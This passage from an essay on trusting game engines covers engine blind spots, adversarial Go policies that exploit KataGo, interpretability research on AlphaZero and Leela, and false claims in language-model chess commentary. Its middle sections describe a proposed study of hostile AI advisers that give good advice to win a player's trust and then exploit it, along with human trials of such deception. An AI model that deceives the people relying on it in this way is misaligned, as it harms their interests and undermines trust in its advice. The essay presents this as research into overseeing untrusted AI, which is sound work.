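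A score that stays the same whatever the players do is a warning sign. In another of Pasini and Grigoryan's examples, the engine gave +0.86 to every move by either side that didn't lose material. They consider that position a fortress too, but they support this with a sample variation and a description of Black's defensive setup rather than a complete proof.

Their article dates from 2019, a year before Stockfish adopted a neural network, and doesn't name the engine. *Diversifying AI* (2023) later tested Stockfish on a set of fortresses called the Penrose positions. Stockfish did better on some, apparently because there were fewer variations to calculate, but failed to recognise others as draws. In one of these, Black has a queen, two rooks and a bishop against four pawns, but his king, queen and rooks are wedged together and can't move. White draws by moving his king and leaving the trapped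 pieces alone. The paper suggests that engines may go wrong once the difference in material passes some threshold.

Neither source covers the engines that players use in 2026, which may handle these particular positions correctly. Tablebases can also hide the weakness, because captures may leave few enough pieces for the engine to look up the result.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Go programs had a more serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, even when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training them took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. They lost to human amateurs, but they had learned to steer KataGo into positions it handled badly.

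In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to repair the weakness. They trained a program on problem positions that people had constructed, trained it over several rounds against new attackers, and changed the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks exploited variations of the same weakness.

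KataGo's excellent record had not revealed this weakness, because ordinary opponents don't look for such positions. Suppose a program always loses once a certain kind of position arises, but this happens in only one ordinary game in 10,000. The weakness lowers the program's rating by less than a tenth of a point, and a tester would need about 30,000 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. But an opponent who can reliably create such a position beats the program almost every time.

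An average therefore depends on who chooses the positions. A chess player preparing an opening who searches hundreds of lines for the one his engine scores highest will tend to pick positions that the engine overrates, even though he isn't trying to fool it.

### When the adviser may want the user to lose

Stockfish's errors are accidental, so a player who knows its record can expect it to keep giving good advice in the same kinds of position. The player couldn't expect this of an adviser that was trying to make them lose, because it could give good advice until they trusted it and then exploit that trust.

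Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study this situation. Before a game, the player receives an adviser much stronger than he is. The adviser may be friendly, or it may be hostile and give plausible advice meant to make him lose. He knows the probability of each but not which one he has. A hostile adviser is likely enough that he would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it.

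Miller and colleagues suggest creating such advisers by training four programs: the player, the two advisers and an opponent that never learns about the advisers. The player would choose a move before hearing any advice, and afterwards could only keep it or switch to a suggested move. This would show when the advice made a difference, and how likely an adviser has to be friendly before the player starts to listen. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news for people who hope to use untrusted AI than one of 20 per cent.

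Following advice can be better than guessing, even when the adviser is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of *N* doors, and the player may open only one. A friendly adviser points to the prize, and a hostile one points to an empty door. If the adviser is friendly with probability *p*, following its advice wins with probability *p*, while guessing wins with probability 1/*N*. The player should therefore follow the advice whenever *p* is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors, following an adviser that is 80 per cent likely to be hostile doubles the player's chance of winning from 10 to 20 per cent.

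Bad advice does little harm in this game because the player would probably have lost anyway. In chess, he usually has more to lose. Let *w* be his chance of winning on his own, *f* his chance if he obeys a friendly adviser and *h* his chance if he obeys a hostile one. He should obey if

*p* > (*w* − *h*) / (*f* − *h*)

In a nearly hopeless position, these chances might be 5, 50 and 0 per cent, and he should obey if *p* is above 10 per cent. In an equal position, they might be 50, 95 and 0 per cent, and he should obey only if *p* is above about 53 per cent.

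Miller and colleagues use another game with doors to show when good advice proves that an adviser is friendly. One door hides a great prize, one a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give away the great prize just to make the player miss the small one. Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*, a stable pattern of play in which the two types of adviser behave differently and so reveal which they are.

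The game can also include a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, but only if the player opens its door second. A hostile adviser would then give him the great prize first to lead him into the trap. It would copy whatever a friendly adviser did to win his trust, so good advice would no longer prove that an adviser is friendly. Likewise, a track record shows that an adviser is friendly only if a hostile one would lose more by building the record than it could gain by exploiting it later.

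The best move may look strange to a human, and a suspicious player will reject it. A friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend moves that also look good to the player, even if they are weaker.

### Trials with human advisers

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a small human version of this experiment. Alex played against a weak chess program with help from three stronger players, who discussed each move with him but did not use engines. Zane advised honestly, while the other two secretly tried to make Alex lose.

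Alex won, but afterwards put a 70 per cent probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. That deceiver had given mostly good advice to earn Alex's trust, and the game ended before he could exploit it. At one point he invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, which turned out to be justified and saved Alex from a bad mistake that Zane had recommended. Later, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to simplify to a winning ending, but the others were too suspicious to agree.

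Alex said he had judged the moves rather than the advisers and had avoided anything risky. He found comparing suggestions much easier than thinking of good moves himself, but doubted that this would work with much stronger advisers. *Deception Chess* also includes a later comment, apparently by the organiser, that only two games ever took place. In the other game, a beginner was sure that one of his advisers was lying, but he still lost. Short of time, he made a capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder.

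Miller and colleagues also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player. *AI debate*, a follow-up on the same forum, tried this with a human writing both sides. In one position, three people who read a finished debate all said they would play the weaker move, including one rated 2100, the level of a strong club player. The difference between the two moves was small, however.

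In another position, a reader questioned both advisers at length. He decided with 75 per cent confidence that the deceptive one was honest, and followed its advice. Stockfish's score for his position fell from +2 to −2 as a result. He had tested the advice carefully but missed the reply that refuted it. When he saw that reply afterwards, he followed the line for six moves by each side and still couldn't see why he was losing.

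## Can the reasons be found inside the engine?

A chess engine's preference between two quiet moves often comes from its neural network, with no line of moves to explain it. Anyone who has the network can record every number it computes, or change some of the numbers and see how the output changes. It is hard to connect those numbers with anything a chess player would recognise.

### Looking for ideas that players already have

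AlphaZero never saw a human game, so if its network contains something like king safety, no programmer put it there. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such ideas with a method called *probing*.

The main part of the network has 20 layers. Each one produces 16,384 numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next. A probe is a simple formula for predicting a human concept from one layer's activations by multiplying each of them by a weight and adding the results. The researchers penalised large weights so that the probe could use only a small part of the layer. They kept it simple because a powerful formula could calculate king safety from the positions of the pieces by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network.

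The concepts were functions that a program can compute from the board. Some were terms from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as mobility, and 116 were custom, such as whether a fork or a pin exists. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes on other positions. As controls, they ran probes on the raw board and tried to predict random numbers.

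For concepts with a range of values, *r*² measures a probe's success. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. In the middle layers of a well-trained network, *r*² for Stockfish 8's total score was above 0.75. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers. For some other concepts, including threats in general, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps, or later layers may store them in a form that a simple formula can't read.

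McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore pending captures because its search plays them out, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

A successful probe shows that a concept can be read off the activations, but not that the network uses the concept to choose a move. Suppose a network records only whether the queens are still on the board. Kings are usually in more danger when the queens are still there, so a probe for king danger would do fairly well even if the network contained nothing about king danger itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a concept from something that merely correlates with it. Changing the position to test this is difficult because changing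 one concept usually changes others. Researchers can alter the activations directly, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

Probing also finds only concepts that someone has already defined. If AlphaZero plays better than any human partly because it has ideas that humans lack, a probe for a known concept such as mobility won't reveal them.

### Looking for ideas that players lack

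Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts unknown to humans. They represented each one as a *concept vector*, a direction in the network's activations. Like a probe, the vector gives each activation a weight, and a high weighted sum means that the concept is strongly present. Nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's choices between continuations in place of labels.

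They started with 3,974 positions in which the final AlphaZero and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, chose different moves. The differences between the two versions had presumably appeared late in training. For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search and recorded the line it preferred and several that it rated clearly worse. They then used a program to search for the vector with the smallest total weight that gave a higher sum along the preferred line than along the rejected ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, the sum had to be lower along the preferred line.

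Suppose a layer has only three activations. After the first move, they are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 4, 1 and 1 in a rejected line. After the second move, they are 3, 6 and 2 in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 5 in the rejected line. Only the second activation is higher in the preferred line both times, so a vector with all its weight on that activation separates the two lines.

With 16,384 activations and few comparisons, a program can easily find a vector that separates the lines by chance. Comparing many rejected lines makes this less likely, and Schut and colleagues added two filters.

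One filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected positions that exemplified its concept, called *prototypes*, and divided them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on the training set, then measured its performance on the test set. In the examples they report, it improved more than a student trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. If the prototypes had nothing in common, training on some of them should not have given it this advantage on the others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

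The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw boards varied in about the same number of directions for both sets, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from a limited number of directions from each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction at every number they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of every 1,000 passed both filters.

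The novelty filter compares the positions that occur in games, not what the players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely use it because his opponents avoid the positions where it matters. A concept that passes the filter is therefore a candidate for new knowledge, and only people can show whether it is new to them.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether a network uses a concept. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a concept vector, the network solved more puzzles involving that concept. But the concepts in this experiment were strategic themes that humans had already labelled, so the result supports the general method more than any of the new concepts.

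### The trial with four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on puzzles for three or four concepts, in three stages with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first had two hours to choose moves and write down their thoughts, then an hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. Each saw 36 or 48 puzzles in total, counting the repeats.

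An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments contained incorrect reasoning. The paper gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to small numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
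| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, White had to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The resulting position is the same as if the bishop had gone to e3 at once, with Black to move in both cases, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

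The pawn on h6 matters in one of AlphaZero's lines. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves his other knight, which opens a line for his bishop to attack the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop take his queen, and recaptures the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine pawns, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth about seven. Schut and colleagues report that White is still better, because the h6 pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable. White would be lost without that pawn.

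After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever, for somewhat different reasons. The move made another black pawn advance less attractive, and the pawn on h6 gave White's pawns a target. A player can use these reasons, but they came from the grandmaster's reading of the lines, since the concept vector was used only to select the puzzle.

This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the study phase, and two of the four new ones afterwards. The concept is hard to define, though. Schut and colleagues describe it as plans that improve a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with tactics, a description that would fit many good plans in chess. They also linked the concept statistically to human concepts, including space. But their full graph of concepts contained 29 per cent of all possible links, so one link doesn't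 narrow the meaning much.

### What the grandmasters' scores can show

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the study phase and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, a difference this large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle after the study phase than before.

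The players solved different sets of puzzles before and after, and Schut and colleagues say that difficulty may have varied.

The paper also describes no control group of players. For the student networks, the researchers compared training on prototypes with training on ordinary positions. A similar control for people would have been a group of grandmasters who spent the hour studying AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. Without one, the players may have improved simply because they learned what kind of answer to expect. Someone who has just missed a dozen strange, quiet moves will probably look for more of them in the next session.

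AlphaZero's move also isn't always the only good one. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw by pushing a pawn. The grandmaster argued that Black could play on without risk and hope for a mistake, and called the pawn push the worst of the drawing moves in practice. That assessment is probably right for a game between humans.

The scoring was also strict in other ways. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, but later missed AlphaZero's pawn advance in another puzzle on the same concept. The player rejected the advance because a black rook could defend the extra material, but AlphaZero's line showed that the rook would be badly placed.

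The trial therefore gives some evidence that top players can learn from these examples. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts, or whether the players became stronger in real games.

### Crediting the score to single pieces

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains a score without looking inside the engine. The method removes pieces from the board in many combinations, has Stockfish 17.1 score what is left, and gives each piece a share of the result. The shares are *Shapley values*, a way of dividing a joint payoff from game theory.

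Suppose White has a king, a rook and a pawn, and Black has only a king. In this invented example, the engine gives White a winning chance of 0.50 with just the kings, 0.95 with the rook added, 0.60 with the pawn added and 0.97 with both. Adding the rook to the kings is worth 0.45, and adding it when the pawn is already there is worth 0.37, so the rook's share is the average, 0.41. The pawn's share is the average of 0.10 and 0.02, or 0.06. The shares add up to 0.47, the difference between 0.50 and 0.97.

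With 20 pieces besides the kings, there are more than a million combinations, so Spinnato samples up to 10,000 and gives the engine a tenth of a second for each. He uses the Lichess formula to convert scores into winning chances. In one position, a free white rook contributes 0.56 to White's side, while a trapped black rook contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, one of White's pawns counts in Black's favour because removing it lets White give checkmate in several of the altered positions.

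A commentator could use the first result to explain that Black is worse because his rook is trapped. But a piece's share is an average over boards that mostly can't arise from the game, and doesn't measure what would happen if the piece were removed now. In the invented example, White would lose only 0.02 if the pawn were removed, although its share is 0.06. Some altered boards are illegal, and the method scores them as draws if switching the side to move doesn't fix them. The shares can also show that a rook is worth little, but a player has to look at the board to see what is restricting it.

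### Following a move through the network

Other researchers have tried to trace the steps a network takes to choose a move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a recent Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. This network, a type called a *transformer*, keeps a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. It repeatedly passes information between squares and processes it within each one.

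A single activation in such a network often takes part in many unrelated calculations. Lin and colleagues therefore trained simplified replacements for the network's components, each of which builds its output from a few active *features* from a large collection. They checked some features against rules. One feature was active only on squares with the player's own pawns. Another marked squares from which the opponent's queen threatened checkmate, but only 67 per cent of the squares it marked fit that description, and it marked only 10 per cent of all the squares that did.

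Three chess players rated the consistency of the features and of the network's ordinary units from 1 to 5. The two kinds of features averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and the ordinary units averaged 2.05. So the features are much easier to interpret, although Lin and colleagues say some remain obscure.

Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with his queen. A white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because a black knight is in the way. Without any search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. The researchers then changed some of its features:

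| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features carrying information from the bishop's square to h7 | 23.4% |
| Mark h7 as a square that Black's rook covers | 9.3% |
| Delete the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The middle two results make sense to a chess player. The checkmate depends on the bishop protecting h7 and the rook not covering it, and the network's probability for the move falls when the feature representing either fact is disturbed. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the features affect the network's choice.

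The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate, yet deleting its feature more than tripled the move's probability. Lin and colleagues think that the network gave too much weight to defence. Without the pawn, White's queen is no longer protected on its current square, which would favour moving it. But if this alone explained the jump, the other likely queen move should also have become more probable, and it dropped from 26.1 to 0.3 per cent. When they directly suppressed the feature connected with the queen's protection, the checkmate gained less than four points, so their explanation accounts for only a small part of the jump.

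They also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two sets had only about 13 features in common, and about three when the network strongly preferred one of the moves. This makes it harder to explain why one move is better than another, because the moves can't be compared on a shared list of terms like the one in Stockfish's handwritten formula.

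*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer design that gives each square its own place in the network, so researchers can see where on the board a feature is active. The team studied the features of one such network, Maia-3, which was trained to predict human moves. Many features matched familiar patterns such as forks and pins, and some made sense only once the researchers could see which squares were active.

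Finding forks and pins in a model of human play is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero, and it reveals little about what a superhuman engine has learned beyond human chess. Monroe and colleagues used the same design to make Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, so a network that is easier to study need not be weaker. But they call their findings about how the network works internally preliminary.

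They also examined two components that help determine which squares exchange information in Maia-3. One is similar from position to position for a given square (average correlation 0.77) and mostly reflects geometry, such as which squares are a rook's move away. The other changes with the position (0.23) but is similar for all squares within a position (0.82), and seems to pick out important pieces. These patterns help researchers know where to look, but they don't explain any particular verdict.

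### Accounts that are faithful and accounts that help

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the engine to its verdict. A faithful explanation may be no use to a player. The feature for the pawn on g2 did hold down the probability of the checkmate, but nobody could learn a chess principle from that. It does give a developer a clue to the mistake and a user a reason to distrust the network in similar positions.

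The grandmaster's comment about the pawn on h6 is the opposite case, because it would help a player in similar positions but nobody has shown that it matches anything in AlphaZero's network. The grandmaster mentioned a target for White's pawns, while Schut and colleagues stressed the queen sacrifice. A player who remembers only the target might provoke the pawn move where it achieves nothing, because the engine's preference depended on something else.

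Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause inside the network and checking whether the verdict changes as predicted. They have to test whether it helps by comparing how people who received the explanation and people who didn't handle new positions without the engine. Lin and colleagues ran the first kind of test, and Schut and colleagues ran the second without a comparison group. An explanation that passed both would come closest to giving a player the engine's own reason.

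### Does learning from examples end the reliance?

In the last phase of the trial, the grandmasters had no verdict from AlphaZero to defer to, so a player who found its move in a new position was making his own judgement. The trial had moved from oracle use to something closer to apprenticeship as Polanyi described it.

But the players had already trusted AlphaZero when they studied its lines and let them change their idea of a good move. If AlphaZero misjudges some class of positions, they may have learned the same mistake, and it will now feel like their own intuition. A player who consults an engine at least knows which judgements came from it. Anand can recheck his opening files when a new program appears, but he can't recheck his intuitions in the same way.

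Playing games will correct some of these mistakes, as it does for anything a player learns from a teacher. It will correct small ones slowly, for the same reason backgammon players could hardly settle their opening moves from experience.

The grandmasters could probably put some of what they learned into words. They had an hour with AlphaZero's lines, and some of their comments gave reasons that another player could check. To find out how much they had learned only as intuition, researchers could ask for a reason with every correct move, then change the position so that the reason no longer applied. A player who understood the idea should now choose a different move, while one who had only learned to recognise AlphaZero's kind of move might play it anyway.

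## Can language models put the engine's reasons into words?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent explanation of any chess move within seconds. They can look up Stockfish's score and main line first, so they don't have to judge the move themselves. But the explanation may be false, or true but unrelated to why the move is good.

### What an engine can pass on

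An engine normally gives a language model a score and some moves, the same information it gives a player. In the earlier example, a quiet bishop move scores 25 centipawns more than a pawn move. The language model can write that the bishop is now more active, as people often write about bishop moves. That may be the reason, but the two scores don't show whether the difference comes from the bishop's activity or from some drawback of the pawn move.

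In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limits a language model. They trained two versions of the same model on six chess tasks, including writing commentary and predicting how interesting people would find a puzzle. Both could consult a Leela network and received its top moves, with probabilities and values, as text. One also received activations from a late layer of the network, converted into 32 extra inputs.

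The version with the activations did better on all the tasks throughout training, while the text-only version made no progress on commentary or puzzle interest. Harini and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt". The gap shows that the activations contain useful information that a list of top moves leaves out, but not that the language model describes this information correctly when it writes for a person. People preferred the commentary from the version with activations, but they may not have been able to tell whether it was true.

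### Are the statements true?

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACT-Eval, a system that checks chess commentary. A language model splits the text into small claims, then checks them with programs that look up where the pieces stand, test whether moves are legal and run Stockfish. In one example, the commentary praised a queen move to e4 for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to invade along the e-file. The move did centralise the queen, but the queen did not attack b4, and a pawn blocked the e-file.

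The researchers collected commentary on 325 moves. When language models had no chess tools, the share of false claims ranged from 10.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share fell from 22.0 per cent without tools to 9.2 per cent with Stockfish and the other tools. ACT-Eval also has a stricter count, which treats a whole statement as false if any part of it is false. By that count, the tools raised GPT-5.4's share of correct statements only from 53.9 to 59.4 per cent.

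The tools helped most with judging whether a move was good. Of the 265 moves in the test, 41 were clearly bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of those were among the 41. It wrote about the other 36 bad moves without calling them mistakes. With tools, it identified all 41 and wrongly criticised two good moves.

Commentary can also be accurate but leave out the main reason for a move. Hebbar and colleagues had lists of the points human experts had made about 125 of the moves. The best model covered 60.9 per cent of those points, and GPT-5.4 covered about 44 per cent with or without tools. In one position, Black gives check with his queen on h4. If White's king moves aside, Black's rook captures a bishop with check, which also uncovers an attack on White's undefended queen. One commentary called the queen check the strongest move and discussed White's exposed king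 and various mating threats. Its claims were defensible, but it never mentioned the rook capture. A player who relied on it would make the right move but might then miss the follow-up that wins the queen.

These error rates may be too low. Four strong club players reviewed 50 of ACT-Eval's decisions. They agreed with 83 to 94 per cent of the errors it had flagged, but with only 14 to 57 per cent of the claims it had passed. The checking model, GPT-5.4 itself, sometimes misread what the tools returned.

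### Does the reader play better?

Cui and colleagues judge a description by how well someone plays after reading it. Stockfish builds a small tree of moves, with its best move for the reader's side and up to three strong replies for the opponent at each turn. A language model describes this tree in a few sentences, and a person or another language model then plays the position while consulting the description.

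After the player's first move, the tester takes up to three of the opponent's best replies and has the player answer each one. Stockfish scores the resulting positions, and play continues only from the one worst for the player. This repeats until the puzzle ends. The tester then uses the Lichess formula to convert Stockfish's final score into a winning chance between 0 and 1.

On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.622 without help and 0.851 with the best descriptions. Stockfish's own moves scored 0.877, so the descriptions closed about 90 per cent of the gap. Giving o3 only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" (an attack on two pieces at once), did not help, and it scored 0.611. A player who knows that a position contains a fork still has to find it. The model scored the same 0.851 when it received Stockfish's tree as data, so putting the tree into words gave it no advantage.

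The researchers also tested 30 students on puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3.

| Help given to the students | Score against the engine's top reply only | Score when testing up to three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Solution from the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
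| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The machine's descriptions did better when the opponent always played the engine's top reply, but the book's solutions did better when the opponent could also play other replies. Someone who tested only the top reply would therefore have picked the wrong winner. The differences between the two kinds of description are small compared with the differences between students, so this reversal is not firm evidence that people explain chess better. It does show why testing other replies matters, since a description that works against the expected reply may fail when the opponent plays something else.

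In one puzzle, the book explains in one sentence that White can give up his queen temporarily because a knight fork wins it back. The machine's description lists White's answers to three of Black's replies, but misidentifies the knight that the queen captures as a pawn. The book's reader knows what White is trying to achieve, so he may find it easier to work out what to do against a reply that neither explanation covers.

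However, the test doesn't require this kind of understanding. A reader can score well by following the instruction "if he takes the queen, give check with the knight" without knowing why it works. That reader is still using an oracle that gives more detailed instructions. The students had the description in front of them throughout, and the study didn't test what they could do afterwards without it. The puzzles also had short, concrete solutions, unlike the quiet positions in which players most often lack a reason.

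### Does the reason hold in other positions?

A good reason should apply to more than one position. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, turned this into a test:

1. They take a position from a master's game in which Stockfish's best move keeps an advantage of about a pawn and another move loses it.
2. Stockfish plays on from both moves in several ways until it reaches quiet positions. Positions that follow the best move and keep the advantage are "positives", and those that follow the weaker move are "negatives".
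3. They also create "nearby negatives" by following the best move but having the stronger side slip later. These boards look much like the positives, but the advantage is gone.
4. A language model sees four positives and four negatives. It must state a property that the positives have and the negatives lack, written as a short program that returns true or false for any board.
5. They run the program on 24 positions that the model hasn't seen, eight of each kind. The score is the lowest of the three success rates.

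The property "Black has a pawn on d6" failed. It was true of the positives and false of the negatives, but it was also true of a nearby negative, so the pawn could not explain the advantage. A property scores zero if it classifies all eight positives and all eight negatives correctly but every nearby negative incorrectly, even though it classifies 16 of the 24 boards correctly.

When the researchers asked Anthropic's Fable 5 model for such properties directly, it scored 3.1 per cent. One of its answers was that White had a queen on d1 and Black had one on a5. The researchers then had the model build a collection of general properties before any moves were explained. The model proposed properties one at a time, and a program counted how often each was true in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for example, was true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions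 and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. The program kept properties that were more common in winning positions and did not largely duplicate one another. To explain a particular move, it chose up to three of these that also fitted the eight visible boards.

This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6 per cent, the best of the eight models tested. The collected properties read more like chess. Anthropic's Opus 5 found one that describes a position from a game between Magnus Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi. Material is level, but White's queen and bishop attack three squares around Black's king, including an undefended one, and Black has no attack of his own.

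The scores are hard to interpret, because tossing a coin for each of the 24 boards would give an average of about 35 per cent. The coin would be right about half the time in each group of eight, but the score is the lowest of the three group results, which is usually about three out of eight. A fixed property tends to be right or wrong about many similar boards at once, so a bad one often scores zero. The average of 29.6 per cent therefore probably combines some good reasons with many failures. The new method does better than simply asking, but a player can't assume that any particular reason it produces is sound.

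Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players which of two explanations better showed why a position was good for one side. The players preferred the new method's explanation in 59.9 per cent of 232 answers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so they may have had no real preference. Two players shown the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The researchers separately used sets of ten properties to choose between continuations. The choices matched Stockfish's more often when the sets had higher scores, which is better evidence that the score measures something about chess.

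The researchers also tried Cui and colleagues' approach on their own test, and the resulting plans scored only 2.4 per cent. A plan that explains how to answer the next few replies can be very helpful in its own position without containing any general property. A player may also know a general property, such as that pressure on the king is good, and still be unable to find the next move.

### Programs that explain their own moves

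One way to try to avoid guessing at another program's reasons is to have the same program choose a move and explain it. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes a small model trained to write out an expert system's reasoning step by step. The model solved 48.1 per cent of its test problems, but it lost all 32 full games that other researchers later had it play against engines.

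*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, which combines a Leela chess network with a small language model. The language model can use the network's activations as it writes each word. The paper estimates QUEEN's rating on the Lichess scale at 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers first trained QUEEN to answer factual questions about the board, then gave it 15,000 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. They then improved it in seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after three promising moves, and another language model merged these texts into an explanation of the original position, including why the alternatives were worse. The researchers discarded merged explanations whose recommended line was illegal or, by Stockfish's evaluation, worse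 than the line in the original explanation, and trained QUEEN on the rest.

This filter checks only the moves, so an explanation that recommends the best move because of a fork that doesn't exist can pass, and the model then learns from it. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that invented ideas can spread through the rounds in this way. QUEEN played best, but it scored only 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess ideas, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, so its own score may be too high, but QUEEN also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 3.30.

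QUEEN could also be copying the Leela network's move and adding a justification afterwards. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves and found that QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's in 53.8 per cent of them. This rules out simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move first and justify it later. In the example they print, the best move appears before any reasons for it. A better test would be to change the written reasons and see whether the move changes.

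### Useful reasons and the engine's own reasons

None of these methods shows that a stated reason is what led an engine to its verdict. Press and Golubev say they don't test this, and they don't examine the inside of Stockfish's network. Testing it would require changes inside the network, like those Lin and colleagues made.

If pressure on the king does tend to win such positions, a player can use that idea even if the engine's score came from something else.

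A language model's explanation is more misleading when the engine is wrong, because it makes the mistake look better supported without adding any evidence. For example, an engine scored a fortress at about +5 although the position was a draw. A language model given only the position and the score could easily write that White's extra bishop wins. White does have an extra bishop, but the conclusion would be false.

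Research outside chess suggests this is a real danger. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw an AI's explanations as well as its answers were more likely to accept the answers, right or wrong. The participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission test questions.

Fluent but false commentary can mislead language models too, even when they have the engine's analysis. Hebbar and colleagues asked a language model to grade chess commentaries, giving it reference commentary and engine analysis but no way to check individual claims. Of the 264 commentaries in which at least half the claims were false, it rated 39.8 per cent as highly relevant. This result doesn't show how people would react.

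Some explanations reduce over-reliance. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. In chess, a line of moves can make advice easier to check. A player who reads that a capture loses to a certain reply can put the reply on the board and look for a defence. If he reads instead that White's pieces are better coordinated, he has nothing specific to check, and a false explanation of this kind may leave him more confident than the bare score would.

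## Could mathematicians come to rely on such verdicts?

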